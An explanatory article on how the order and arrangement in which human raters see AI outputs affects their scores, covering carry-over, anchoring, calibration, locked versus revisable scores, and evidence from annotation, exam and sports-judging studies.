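# Sequential and Independent Rating of AI Outputs: Order Effects and Permitted Revision

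## How outputs are shown and scored, and what an independent rating is

Human evaluation of AI outputs means asking people to judge what a model has produced, such as a translation, a chatbot's answer, a synthetic voice, or a picture. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of research on natural language generation from 2020 to 2025, uses the term only when people assess outputs that a model has already generated. This excludes collecting human labels to train a model and scoring by another model. People may score each output on a scale, rank several, choose the better of two, or pick the best and worst of a set.

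*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes human ratings as the ground truth for checking automatic metrics and as the data for training new ones, so distorted ratings affect both the checks and the new metrics. Yet 55 of the 82 translation-model papers that Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed in *Pearmut*, all from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2025, reported no human evaluation.

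Raters cost money, so each one usually judges many outputs in a sitting, and how that sitting is arranged can change the scores. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of one labelling task, using tweets rather than AI outputs. When annotators labelled both hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, 26.8% of the annotations were hate speech. When annotators labelled their whole batch for hate speech and then again for offensive language, the share was 33.5%. Both groups had the same tweets and definitions.

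### One rater, four answers

Suppose a rater scores four chatbots' answers to the same question on the 0 to 100 scale used in Direct Assessment, a common protocol for rating translations. The rater gives answer A 70, B 85, C 60 and D 90. Then, with D fresh in mind, the rater goes back and lowers A to 60.

A now has a first score of 70, which the rater gave before seeing any later output, and a final score of 60, which stands when the rater finishes. For B, C and D, the first and final scores are the same. The change affects the ranking, because A beats C by ten points on first scores but ties with it on final scores.

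Whoever set up this session made four decisions, and could have made any of them differently.

The rater saw the answers one at a time. The alternative is a joint display, which shows two or more outputs for the same input on one screen. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes an open-source platform for rating generated audio, images, video and text, with one mode that shows single items and another that shows two outputs of the same prompt side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) shows up to four translations on a screen, each with its own score.

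The rater also used an immediate form, which a rater completes right after one output and before the next appears. With a deferred form, the rater sees all the outputs before scoring any. Some studies use both. In *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (2025), participants rated each step of machine-written instructions before seeing the next, then rated the instructions as a whole. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used a deferred form. Raters worked through five rounds of generated images, then entered a rating mode and scored the images from every round. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) also deferred its scaled ratings until raters had compared every pair of outputs for a prompt.

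The rater could go back to A because the session had permitted revision, a rule that lets raters return to earlier outputs and change their scores. Under the opposite rule, every score is a locked score, which the rater cannot change after submitting it. Translation raters have often worked under something close to a lock, though no one argued for it. Zouhar and colleagues point out that common annotation tools, unlike their own protocol, do not let people return to an earlier screen, even after they discover a new kind of error. Locking is separate from the timing of the form. An immediate form can record two scores for A if revision is permitted, but only the first if scores are locked. A deferred form records no first score for A, B or C under either rule.

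Finally, the same person scored all four answers. With a larger budget, the designer could recruit a different rater for each answer. An isolated rating is a score from a rater who has seen no other output in the study. Using different raters for each *model* does not guarantee isolated ratings. On the platform of Spanio and colleagues, for example, a researcher can assign each participant to a single condition, typically one model. But a condition may hold many outputs, in which case the participant still rates a series.

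Experimental psychologists call this last decision a choice between within-subjects and between-subjects designs. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, divided the complications of giving one person several treatments into three kinds: practice, sensitisation (putting treatments next to each other draws attention to their differences) and carry-over (one treatment still acts while the researcher measures the next). His examples were motor skills, room lighting and drugs. Similar complications could easily arise for a rater who has reached the fourth chatbot answer.

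An order effect is any change in scores caused by the order in which outputs appear. It is a position effect if it depends on how early or late an output appears, for instance if whichever output comes first is scored more harshly. It is carry-over if it depends on which output or score came just before, which is a narrower sense of the term than Greenwald's.

C's 60 followed directly on B's 85. Imagine that raters who see only C give it 68 on average. A 60 after B would then point to contrast, carry-over that pushes a score away from the previous one, while a 75 would point to assimilation, which pulls the score towards it. (A single rater could not settle the matter, since this one may simply dislike C.)

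Anchoring means adjusting too little from a number or judgment already in mind, which can be a rater's own earlier score. A rater who would give A 50 if starting afresh may lower it only to 60 because they first gave it 70. Calibration means working out, over a series of outputs, which level of quality earns which score. When scoring D, the rater has already used 60, 70 and 85 and has some idea of what deserves a 90, but they had much less to go on when they first scored A.

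### Independent of what?

Papers routinely describe their ratings as independent. The term is ambiguous on its own, because a rating can be independent of at least three things: other raters, other outputs, and the rater's own earlier scores.

Most often, an independent rating is one made without seeing other raters' scores. In *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for AI systems, every sampled output received two ratings, and each rater submitted before seeing the other's. A third rater settled disagreements. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) kept the ratings apart more strictly. Two raters each judged 528 items (three candidate responses in each of 176 situations), and the search for disagreements began only after both files were complete and locked. The two raters then resolved 100 items together. Locking the finished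 files protected each rater's scores from the other's, but it could not prevent item 300 from influencing how a rater judged item 301.

Ratings can be independent between raters without being independent of the other outputs each rater has seen. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 raters independently scored the same 30 machine-made illustrated explanations, one per page. By the last page, each rater had seen 29 other explanations, plus five more in a pilot round.

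"In isolation" is also ambiguous in this way. It can mean that each screen shows one output, or that the rater has not seen other outputs before. Zouhar and colleagues use the phrase for the usual practice of showing one translation per screen. In their own experiment, a translator who worked through a document in that condition saw all twelve translations of it, two of them duplicates, on successive screens, so the later ratings were isolated only in the first sense.

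A rater's earlier scores can affect later ones, separately from any effect of the earlier outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people graded a language model's outputs while a tool called EvalGen built automatic checks to match their grades. One participant said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, in order to stay consistent with previous grades. Locking scores would not have prevented this, because the participant could still have remembered the earlier grades.

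*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is a useful test of these distinctions because it describes its rating procedure unusually explicitly. The benchmark tests image generators on prompts that call for factual knowledge. For its open-ended part, three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. They could not see one another's scores, but they could see the evidence from an automatic judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had checked the image against a list of questions about its content. Yu and colleagues state that "independent" here describes the ratings across annotators and does not imply that the annotators were blinded to the judge.

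The initial scores are therefore independent of other raters. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.7172. The three annotators agreed exactly on 57.02% of the rating items and differed by one point on another 30.17%. They differed by two or more points on the remaining 12.81%. Those items went to review and adjudication, so their final scores can reflect more than one person's view.

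The annotators' scores were not independent of other outputs, because they had trained on shared examples, rated a pilot set and discussed their disagreements before the formal rating. It is unclear whether each score was independent of the annotator's own earlier scores, because the quality-control rules don't cover the order of the images or returning to an earlier one.

The judge's evidence is another source of dependence, outside the three headings, because all three annotators share it. If the judge misreads a diagram, annotators who never speak to each other can make the same mistake, which raises alpha, the agreement figure. Kern and colleagues similarly warn that annotators who review machine-suggested labels may anchor on them, though their experiment did not test this.

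Shared mistakes were probably rare in KnowVis, since the judge's answers matched human annotations 98.44% of the time on 50 sampled cases from the open-ended part. The likelier problem seems to be that all the annotators look first where the judge has looked. This would probably matter most for overall satisfaction, where factual errors legitimately count, and least for image quality, where annotators are told to disregard them. Yu and colleagues concede that factual errors may still influence how annotators perceive image quality. Measuring the effect would take a second group of annotators who rate the same images without the evidence.

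### What each score can depend on

The table shows which influences each arrangement allows. These influences may not affect the score, since a rater who ignored everything except the current answer would give the same score in every row.

| Score | Outputs it can depend on | Own scores it can depend on | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated rating | That output only | None | A's 70, if the rater saw no practice answers |
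| First score of output *k* | Outputs 1 to *k* | Scores of outputs 1 to *k* − 1 | C's 60, given after A and B |
| Final score after permitted revision | All outputs | All earlier scores, including its own first score | A's 60, given after all four answers and after the 70 |
| Score on a deferred form | All outputs | Scores already on the form | None; it would be any score first given after reading D |

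With an immediate form, later outputs cannot influence a score, but earlier ones can. When the rater gives A a 70, answers B, C and D have had no influence. By the time the rater gives D a 90, they have three answers and three scores in mind. One rater who works through a series of *n* outputs therefore produces one isolated rating, for the first output, and *n* − 1 scores given in the context of earlier outputs. Shuffling the order for each rater spreads the influence of earlier outputs more evenly but does not remove it.

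Often no ratings are isolated, because practice items count as outputs too. In *EduIllustrate*, 20 raters each judged 30 explanations, which makes 600 pairs of rater and explanation. Each rater's first explanation could have been rated in isolation, giving 20 isolated pairs, but the raters had already seen outputs in a pilot round, so there were none. Isolating all 600 would have taken 600 raters and no pilot round.

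Statistical corrections do not solve this problem. When one participant rates several outputs, the default analysis in Spanio and colleagues' platform accounts for the repeated measurements instead of treating them as independent. This is right because a harsh rater is harsh throughout. But it corrects the estimate of uncertainty, not the score itself, if contrast with B has lowered C's rating.

Isolated ratings also depend on context, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the true scores and all other ratings as contaminated. Greenwald argued that a single treatment presented alone is itself a context. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) later demonstrated this in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*. They asked each participant how large one number was, with an unnumbered slider for the answer. On a scale recorded from 1 to 10, people who saw −2 placed it at 2.37 on average, while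 other people placed 2 at 1.58. Similarly, people who saw 9 rated it larger on average than others rated 009.

Presumably no participant thought that −2 exceeds 2. The likeliest explanation is that participants compared each number with a different set, one with negative numbers and one without. The effect has limits. In an older and better-known result, people rated 9 as larger than 221. That result reversed on the slider, and Leong and colleagues attributed the original finding to confusion with its 1-to-10 response scale.

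These were judgments of numbers, so applying the result to AI outputs is an analogy, though a plausible one. A rater who sees only answer A has to compare it with something, perhaps an answer from the last chatbot they used. If A is a limerick and C is a legal summary, the two isolated ratings may rest on very different standards.

### The case for scoring at once

The argument for immediate forms has three premises:

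1. Memory of an output fades, so a rater who scores A after reading D is scoring a weaker memory of A.
2. Later outputs colour the judgment of earlier ones.
3. The researchers want the rater's first impression.

If all three hold, raters should score each output before they see the next one. If the researchers want only the first impression, they should also lock the scores.

How much fading memory matters depends on the medium and the interface. A spoken answer is gone once it has played, but text can stay in view, as the earlier steps did for the raters of sewing instructions. A deferred form can also show part of the record again. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, raters saw their chosen images highlighted while they scored each round. Raters then have less to remember when they fill in a deferred form, but experiments on form timing are needed to measure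 the remaining loss.

The premise that later outputs can change a rater's view of earlier ones supports an immediate form less than it seems to. If D can change the rater's view of A, then A can presumably change the rater's view of D, and an immediate form prevents only the first of these effects. It keeps the other three answers from affecting A's score, but A, B and C can all still affect D's. With a deferred form, the rater at least scores all four answers after seeing the same set, though they will have read some more recently than others.

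The remaining premise, about first impressions, is a claim about the purpose of the study. It is true when a user will encounter the product only once. For example, someone might ask a chatbot a question, read one answer and act on it without ever seeing what other systems would have written.

It is false when the people who will use the results see alternatives. A company choosing between four chatbots wants to know how A looks to someone who knows what D can do, and for this purpose the revised 60 is more accurate than the 70. This follows from Greenwald's general rule that an experiment's setting should resemble the setting to which the researcher wants to generalise. His example was persuasive messages, which people usually encounter in groups, as on a newspaper's opinion page.

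If raters do not yet know what they are looking for, locking their grades can keep grades in the data that are based on a rule they later abandon. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, two participants began by failing any output that listed an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns, so their early grades reflected a rule they no longer held. The paper calls this criteria drift and describes the result as "a dependent, rather than independent assessment of quality". Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades and were glad that the tool let them.

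A revised score is not necessarily better than the original. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people wrote criteria before and after seeing a model's outputs. Afterwards they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some earlier themes became less prominent. The paper does not establish how much of this was a real change in standards and how much was a response to peculiarities of the outputs.

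The same doubt applies to A. If D mentioned a drug interaction that A had left out, the rater learned something about A, and 60 is the more accurate score. If D was merely longer and better formatted, 70 may have been fairer. Researchers who cannot tell in advance which to expect can keep both scores. The platform that Zouhar and Kocmi built, for example, lets annotators redo a rating without losing the earlier one.

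## How the previous output changes the next score

In the example, C scored 60 right after B scored 85. If a poor answer had come before C instead, C might have scored higher or lower than 60, and there are good reasons to expect either.

The obvious cause of contrast is that an excellent B raises the annotator's standard, so an ordinary C looks worse than it would alone. Another cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that even a short run should mirror the overall mix. An annotator who expects about half of all statements to be false, and has just marked one false, will lean towards marking the next one true. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) cites Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), who found the fallacy in the decisions of loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

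Assimilation can arise when the rater focuses on what B and C have in common and so credits C with some of B's merit. It can also arise when the rater starts from B's score of 85 and adjusts downward too little. Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

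A raised standard and the gambler's fallacy predict a negative correlation between each score and the one before it, while anchoring and attention to shared features predict a positive one. The sign of the correlation therefore can't identify the cause.

Consecutive scores can be correlated without carry-over. A lenient rater gives high scores after high scores because nearly all of that rater's scores are high. A rater who loses concentration for ten outputs may score all ten too generously, without any of them affecting the next. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out carry-over either, because anchoring in some raters can cancel out contrast in others.

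Experiments could separate these causes. The gambler's fallacy should be stronger after three identical labels than after one. If raters read B without scoring it, they can't anchor on its score of 85, but B can still raise their standard for C.

### Carry-over in crowd work

Mathur and colleagues looked for carry-over in existing data from online crowd workers. For each dataset they fitted a regression of this form:

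*score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × quality + noise*

Quality here is an expert's rating of the same item or, for translations, the average score from at least 15 good workers. If workers respond only to the current item, β₁ is zero. For labels with two options, Mathur and colleagues used the logistic version, in which β₁ is a change in log odds. They also controlled for how often each worker chose "true" overall, to account for lenient raters.

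Two of the datasets had labels of this kind, and neither involved AI outputs. In textual entailment, workers decided whether one text followed from another. In event ordering, they decided which of two events happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event ordering, both statistically significant. If a worker would otherwise be equally likely to choose either label, having just chosen "true" rather than "false" lowers the chance of choosing "true" again from 50% to about 46% in entailment and 36% in event ordering.

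When the analysis included every worker, neither coefficient was significant. Mathur and colleagues suggest that some workers gave everything the same label to finish quickly, and these workers would show no carry-over.

They leave open whether the negative sign comes from contrast in quality or from the gambler's fallacy. For event ordering, the fallacy seems more likely. The answer "the first event came first" is no higher in quality than its opposite, so it is hard to see how one item could raise the standard for the next.

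The only machine outputs in the study were English translations of Spanish news stories, taken from a 2013 competition. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how much of a human reference translation's meaning each one captured, scoring 100 items in a sitting. For good workers, β₁ was positive here (0.030, from 48,216 ratings) and highly significant.

This effect is small. If B had scored 85 instead of 60, a coefficient of 0.030 would raise C's score by 0.75 points. The coefficient for quality was 0.741, about 25 times as large. Among workers who failed the quality checks, however, β₁ was 0.192 and the coefficient for quality was only 0.256, so the previous score mattered about three-quarters as much as the translation's quality. The slider started at the midpoint for each translation, so the effect probably didn't come from workers leaving it where they had set it for the previous one.

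The effect also shrank as good workers rated more items, from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 items to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last, probably because they were still learning to use the scale at the start. It fell even more steeply for moderately reliable workers, from 0.063 to 0.014, but did not decline for the rejected workers (0.179, 0.173 and 0.225). A short session of, say, 20 translations would consist entirely of early ratings, so carry-over might affect it more than these averages suggest.

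Mathur and colleagues also examined ratings of the emotions in human-written news headlines. They found no significant carry-over for any single emotion. When they pooled all the emotions, they found a slight negative correlation, but it disappeared among good workers. Carry-over may have been weak partly because workers rated each headline on seven qualities, so six other ratings came between one score for anger and the next. If so, asking several questions about each output might weaken carry-over. But with only 1,000 ratings per emotion, a small effect could also have gone undetected.

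### Why fifteen workers were no cure

To estimate the worst case, Mathur and colleagues sorted the translations into three equal groups by the score of the preceding translation. Translations that followed a high-scoring one averaged 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The standard deviation is that of an individual worker's scores, so the gap would be 3.6 points for a worker with a standard deviation of 20 points.

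Averaging scores from more workers narrowed the gap only slightly, from 0.14 with five workers to 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen. Normally, averaging can reduce the influence of individual raters more than this.

Mathur and colleagues explain that averaging scores across workers does not remove the effect of the previous translation, because every worker who rated a given set of translations saw it in the same order. Each score is roughly the sum of the translation's quality, the effect of the previous translation, and the worker's own quirks. Quirks differ from worker to worker, so they tend to cancel out in an average. But if translation 41 was excellent, it raised everyone's score for translation 42, and that increase remains in the average however many workers are added with the same order. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn the effect into noise that averages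 out.

The gap of 0.18 is hard to square with a coefficient of 0.030. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart on average, so the coefficient predicts a gap of only about 0.07. Two features of the analysis may explain the difference:

- The comparison of groups does not control for quality. The study used only 12 sets of translations, each in a fixed order, so if good translations happened to follow good ones slightly more often, that would add to the gap. It would also survive averaging, just as carry-over does.
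- The regression does control for quality, but it uses the average score of workers who had all seen the same order. That average already contains some of the carry-over, so controlling for it probably makes 0.030 an underestimate.

The true gap for a single worker is therefore probably between 0.07 and 0.18. The larger figure was significant at the 0.001 level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

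Mathur and colleagues did not expect carry-over to change the ranking of translation systems much, because the systems appeared in random order and, over many translations, each should follow good and bad ones about equally often. Scores for individual translations are still biased, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to study errors or to train an automatic metric. A dishonest organiser could also exploit the effect by always placing a favoured system's output right after a good one.

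When all the workers rate the translations in the same order, researchers can also mistake an order effect for reliability. If translation 41 pushes everyone's next score in the same direction, the workers will agree slightly more than they otherwise would.

### Later studies point in both directions

The translations in that study came from systems that are now 13 years old. Current models make far fewer errors, so consecutive outputs probably differ less in quality and affect each other's scores less. But the differences between systems have shrunk too, so a smaller bias could still affect comparisons between them. No one appears to have repeated the regression on outputs from current models. Later work mostly covers other materials and does not settle which direction of bias to expect.

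Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, ran 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, who rated how positive human-written product reviews were on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators could not change a score once they had given it. In some experiments, everyone began with the most extreme reviews. Starting with the three most positive reviews lowered scores overall, and starting with the two most negative raised them.

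Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, but the effect is in the direction of contrast. The term is confusing because an anchor can be either a number from which the rater adjusts, which should keep later scores close to it, or a standard of comparison, which should make later reviews look worse after a glowing one. They describe the anchor as a biased reference point, which fits the second meaning better. The gambler's fallacy could produce the same pattern, since an annotator who has given three 5s in a row may feel that a low score is due.

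The evidence for a shift in average scores depends on whether the averages cover the same reviews in every condition. Taking the three most positive reviews out of a set lowers its average, even if no one's judgment changes.

Their more informative measure is error, the difference between each annotator's score and the average score from a large group who saw the reviews in random orders. The average error was 0.58 points with no practice reviews, 0.54 when annotators first rated three random reviews, and 0.47 when they first rated three that the researchers had chosen by rules learned from earlier data. The rules favoured starting with a review that was neither very positive nor very negative, followed by a very negative one and then a middling one. The choice of practice items therefore seems to matter, at least for reviews, and it may be a mistake to open an evaluation with the most impressive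 output.

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had annotators rate 1,000 human-written texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator described a similar effect in an interview. After several subjective texts in a row, they said, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is also contrast, but it is one person's impression, and Gailit and colleagues did not measure the effect.

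Each Estonian annotator rated the items in a separate random order, so carry-over would appear as disagreement between annotators rather than as a shared bias. Gailit and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why their annotators agreed only moderately. But if the effect was close to the 0.030 for translations, it could explain very little, because a coefficient of that size accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Differences in what people mean by "subjective" are a much more likely explanation.

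Gailit and colleagues also cite *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), which reported order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. Such effects could be carry-over, but they could also be position effects if annotators grow tired or become used to offensive material.

Unlike these studies, an experiment for the polling company YouGov used AI outputs. In *The impact of image order and respondent instructions on subjective image ratings*, Arteaga (2025) had 3,218 US adults rate three AI-generated photographs of men, one at a time and in random order. Respondents rated how attractive a woman on a dating site would find each man, from 0 to 20, so they were judging the man rather than the quality of the image. The average scores were 14.3 for the most attractive face, 11.3 for the middle one and 7 for the least attractive.

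Arteaga predicted contrast before collecting the data. The middle and most attractive faces scored higher after the least attractive one, as predicted, but not significantly. Both significant differences went against the prediction. The least attractive face scored higher after the most attractive one than when it came first, and the most attractive face scored lower after the middle one than when it came first.

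Arteaga compared each image's later ratings with ratings from people who saw it first. First ratings are a useful baseline because they are isolated ratings, but position and the previous image change together in this comparison. Respondents might, for example, give less extreme scores after the first image, whatever that image was, so the comparison isn't enough to conclude that people assimilate when they rate images. A better comparison keeps the position similar and varies only the previous image. In that comparison, the most attractive face's rating rose slightly after the least attractive face and fell after the middle one, as contrast predicts.

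Respondents who had first imagined a very attractive person at the top of the scale and a very unattractive one at the bottom showed fewer significant order differences. This is weak evidence that the instructions helped, because the number of significant results depends on group size as well as effect size.

For recent language models, the nearest evidence comes from the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, which included outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. A translation scored about 0.5 points lower out of 100, on average, when a stronger one was on the same screen. This is contrast within a screen rather than carry-over from one screen to the next. The experiment could also test carry-over, since one condition showed a single translation per screen, but the published analysis covers only the effect of neighbours on the same screen.

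These results make it hard to defend a general rule that a good output lowers the next score. The only direct estimate of carry-over for machine-generated text is small and positive, and it comes from old systems. Contrast appears more often with human-written texts, especially after several extreme items, but the evidence includes an interview and a set of averages that are difficult to interpret. For a new kind of output, researchers would do better to measure carry-over than to assume its direction and correct for it.

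### When the anchor is on the screen

So far the possible anchor has been the rater's own previous score, but researchers sometimes supply one by showing an example with a stated score. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested this with replies from three early chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 77 crowd workers to rate replies with or without a reference reply on the screen. The reference had a stated value of 100 for both readability and coherence, and workers could give any number.

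The reference reply acted as an anchor and raised scores. When workers answered both questions on one screen, the average was 72.94 with the reference and 58.92 without it. When each question had its own screen, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25. A contrast effect would have lowered scores, since the reference was a real reply from an online discussion and would presumably have made the chatbots' replies look worse.

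Agreement between workers mostly rose too. On one screen, agreement on readability rose from 0.74 to 0.921, and on coherence from 0.76 to 0.855. On separate screens, agreement on coherence rose from 0.151 to 0.727, while agreement on readability fell from 0.874 to 0.835. Santhanam and colleagues warn that anchoring may produce this kind of consistency. Raters who all drift towards 100 will agree more, whether or not their judgment has improved.

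A more favourable interpretation is that part of the rise in both scores and agreement could come from workers sharing a scale, which is what researchers want an example to provide. When a scale has no fixed ends, workers without the reference have to invent a unit, and one person's 50 may be another's 90. With the reference, they all know what 100 means.

The results by working speed are consistent with this. In the one-screen condition, workers who finished faster than average gave similar scores with the reference (73.53 on average) and without it (71.19). Slower workers' scores averaged 72.35 with the reference and 39.65 without it. These groups had at most 11 people each, and on an open-ended scale a few people who prefer small numbers can greatly lower an average.

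Workers saw either both the number and the reference reply or neither, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Santhanam and colleagues planned a further study to test them separately. Showing the same reply with a value of 50 might be even more useful. If scores roughly halved and workers ranked the replies in the same order, the number would mainly be setting the scale workers used. If the rankings changed as well, the number would also be affecting how workers judged the replies.

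Earlier scores can also shift the ratings of model judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of people. Kapetanovic and colleagues labelled answers as revisions and gave each one a random low score, supposedly from an earlier attempt. Seven of eight models rated the answers lower on average with this information than without it.

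## How raters settle their scale during a session

The first output in a series may get a different score than it would in fifth or fiftieth place, even though carry-over from earlier outputs cannot affect it. Raters take time to calibrate, so they may judge the same answer by one standard early on and by another later. Most of the evidence for this comes from sport and oral exams, and very little from ratings of AI outputs.

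### How a better answer lowers the others

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965 to explain how people turn impressions into ratings. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, write its range part as:

*R = (S − Smin) / (Smax − Smin)*

S is the rater's impression of one item, and Smin and Smax are the impressions of the worst and best items in the same context.

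Suppose a rater has read four answers, the worst with an impression of 20 and the best with 60, and now reads a fifth with an impression of 50. Its range value is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The sixth answer has an impression of 80. If the rater now went back to the fifth, its range value would be (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, which is 25 points lower on the same scale even though the answer hasn't changed.

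The frequency part of the theory depends on rank, which changes less here. If the fifth answer beat three of the first four, its frequency value was 0.75. After the sixth answer, it beats three of the other five, so the value falls to 0.6. The theory predicts a rating between the range value and the frequency value. With equal weights, the fifth answer's rating drops from 75 to 55.

Such shifts should be most common early on. If the order is random and there are no ties, the chance that the *n*th output is a new best or a new worst is 2/*n*, which is two in three for the third output, one in five for the tenth and one in fifty for the hundredth. In a series of 20, about four of the ten outputs after the first will extend the range, and only one or two of the rest will.

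However, the formula doesn't explain why raters would be cautious at the start. With two outputs, the worse one has a range value of 0 and the better one 1, so a rater who went only by the outputs seen so far would give extreme scores almost immediately. (With one output, the formula divides zero by zero.) If early scores are mild, raters must either bring a range from past experience or deliberately hold back.

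### The case that raters hold back

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) argues that judges avoid extreme ratings early in a series because they do not yet know how good the best performance will be or how bad the worst.

The next premise is that extreme scores are risky until the rater's scale is settled. Suppose a professor gives the first student in an oral exam an A, and the third student turns out to be far better. The third can only get an A too, so two very different performances share a grade. If the professor fails the first student, everyone who does about as badly has to fail too. A grade of B, C or D leaves at least one grade above it and one below it.

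The last premise is that people dislike being inconsistent, so they keep to the middle of the scale until they know the range of performances. A good performance therefore gets a higher score late in the series than early, and a poor one gets a lower score.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the scale and the rules. On a 100-point slider, a rater can give an excellent first answer 90 and still have ten points left for better ones, while a rater who gives it the top of five categories has no room left. The risk also depends on scores being locked, because a professor who can later change an A to a B isn't committed to the A.

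Unkelbach and Memmert expect the effect only where quality is open to interpretation, and expect it to be stronger when more is at stake and when the series is longer. They reason that the first performance is less likely to deserve an extreme category in a long series. This is true if the category is reserved for the single best of *n* performances, because the first has a one in *n* chance of being the best, but its chance of being in the top 5% is 5% in a series of any length. The prediction about length therefore fits raters who save the top score for the best output better than raters who give it to anything above a fixed standard.

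### Evidence from gymnastics, exams and soccer

In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012) had 41 judges rate the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Each judge rated only that performance, but some expected a series. Of the 21 who expected one performance, 42.9% chose "bad" and 14.3% chose "good", so 57.2% gave an extreme score. Of the 20 who expected a series of eight, 20% chose "bad" and 5% chose "good", for a total of 25%.

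Nobody had seen an earlier performance, so neither carry-over nor a change in the range can explain the gap. But the groups were small, and these percentages represent 12 of 21 judges against 5 of 20. A simple chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one of the 12 had chosen "average" instead, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

The two groups' ratings differed even though both groups rated the output without having seen any others. If this result is right, a rater who knows that 29 more outputs are coming may give the first one a less extreme score than someone recruited to rate that output alone. Researchers who use each rater's first score as a cheaper substitute for separate ratings could therefore underestimate how often people find an output excellent or terrible.

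Unkelbach and Memmert also describe two experiments that tested the effect of position directly, using oral exams. The judges were 85 students and 16 professors who had experience as examiners. They graded videos of six exams, with a clearly good or clearly poor one in position 1 or position 5. Good exams received an A in 11.5% of cases at position 5 and never at position 1. Poor exams received an F in 30.6% of cases at position 5 and 22.4% at position 1. Professors, like students, gave fewer extreme grades at position 1, so hiring experts may not prevent the effect.

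These results are less specific than the gymnastics one. By position 5, a judge has four other exams to compare with, so contrast alone could make a good exam look better after weaker ones and a poor exam look worse after stronger ones, even if the judge had not avoided extreme scores early on. The question was still open in 2023, when Zorn and Unkelbach treated calibration and contrast as competing explanations in *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?*

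The idea came from soccer. Across 1,836 games in Germany's top league, referees gave far fewer yellow cards, the warning for a serious foul, in the first 15 minutes than later. Games may be calmer at the start, so Unkelbach and Memmert had referees judge ten videotaped fouls that experts had picked as having about a 50% chance of justifying a card. Referees who saw the fouls in the order of a game gave cards for 36.4% of them, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each scene on its own, in random order.

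Both groups judged ten fouls, so it seems to matter whether judges think of their decisions as one series. But referees have reasons to delay showing cards, and these don't apply to raters of chatbot answers. A player shown an early yellow card spends most of the game one offence away from being sent off, and some referees may hold cards back to keep control of the game.

### Other reasons why position matters

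Decision by sampling, a model by Stewart, Chater and Brown, predicts the same pattern without assuming that raters try to be consistent. In this model, people compare an item with a sample of others that come to mind and judge it by how many it beats. At the start of a session, the sample comes from long-term memory, which includes some of the best and worst examples the rater has seen. Later it comes from the session itself, where the range is usually narrower.

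For example, a rater might first compare a chatbot answer with ten they recall from past use. It beats seven of them, so it ranks at 70%. Later in the session, the rater compares the same answer with six others from the study. It beats five, so it now ranks at 83%. A poor answer would move down in the same way.

The two explanations differ on whether raters' expectations matter. Telling raters that more outputs are coming should make the first score milder if they hold back to stay consistent, but should make no difference if they only compare with a sample, because raters who are told and raters who aren't have the same kind of memories. The gymnastics experiment favours holding back, but much of the evidence against decision by sampling therefore comes from its 41 participants. Unkelbach and Memmert themselves call the evidence suggestive.

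Scores can also rise for good and poor items alike. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, found this in a television dance contest, in university grades and in an experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes all three. The three dance judges gave 5,511 scores, and their averages rose over 20 seasons. In 991 course sections, grades rose from about a B+ to an A− as the same instructor repeated a course about 20 times. In the experiment, 168 students rated ten short stories in random order, one a day over two weeks, and tended to like each story more than the one before.

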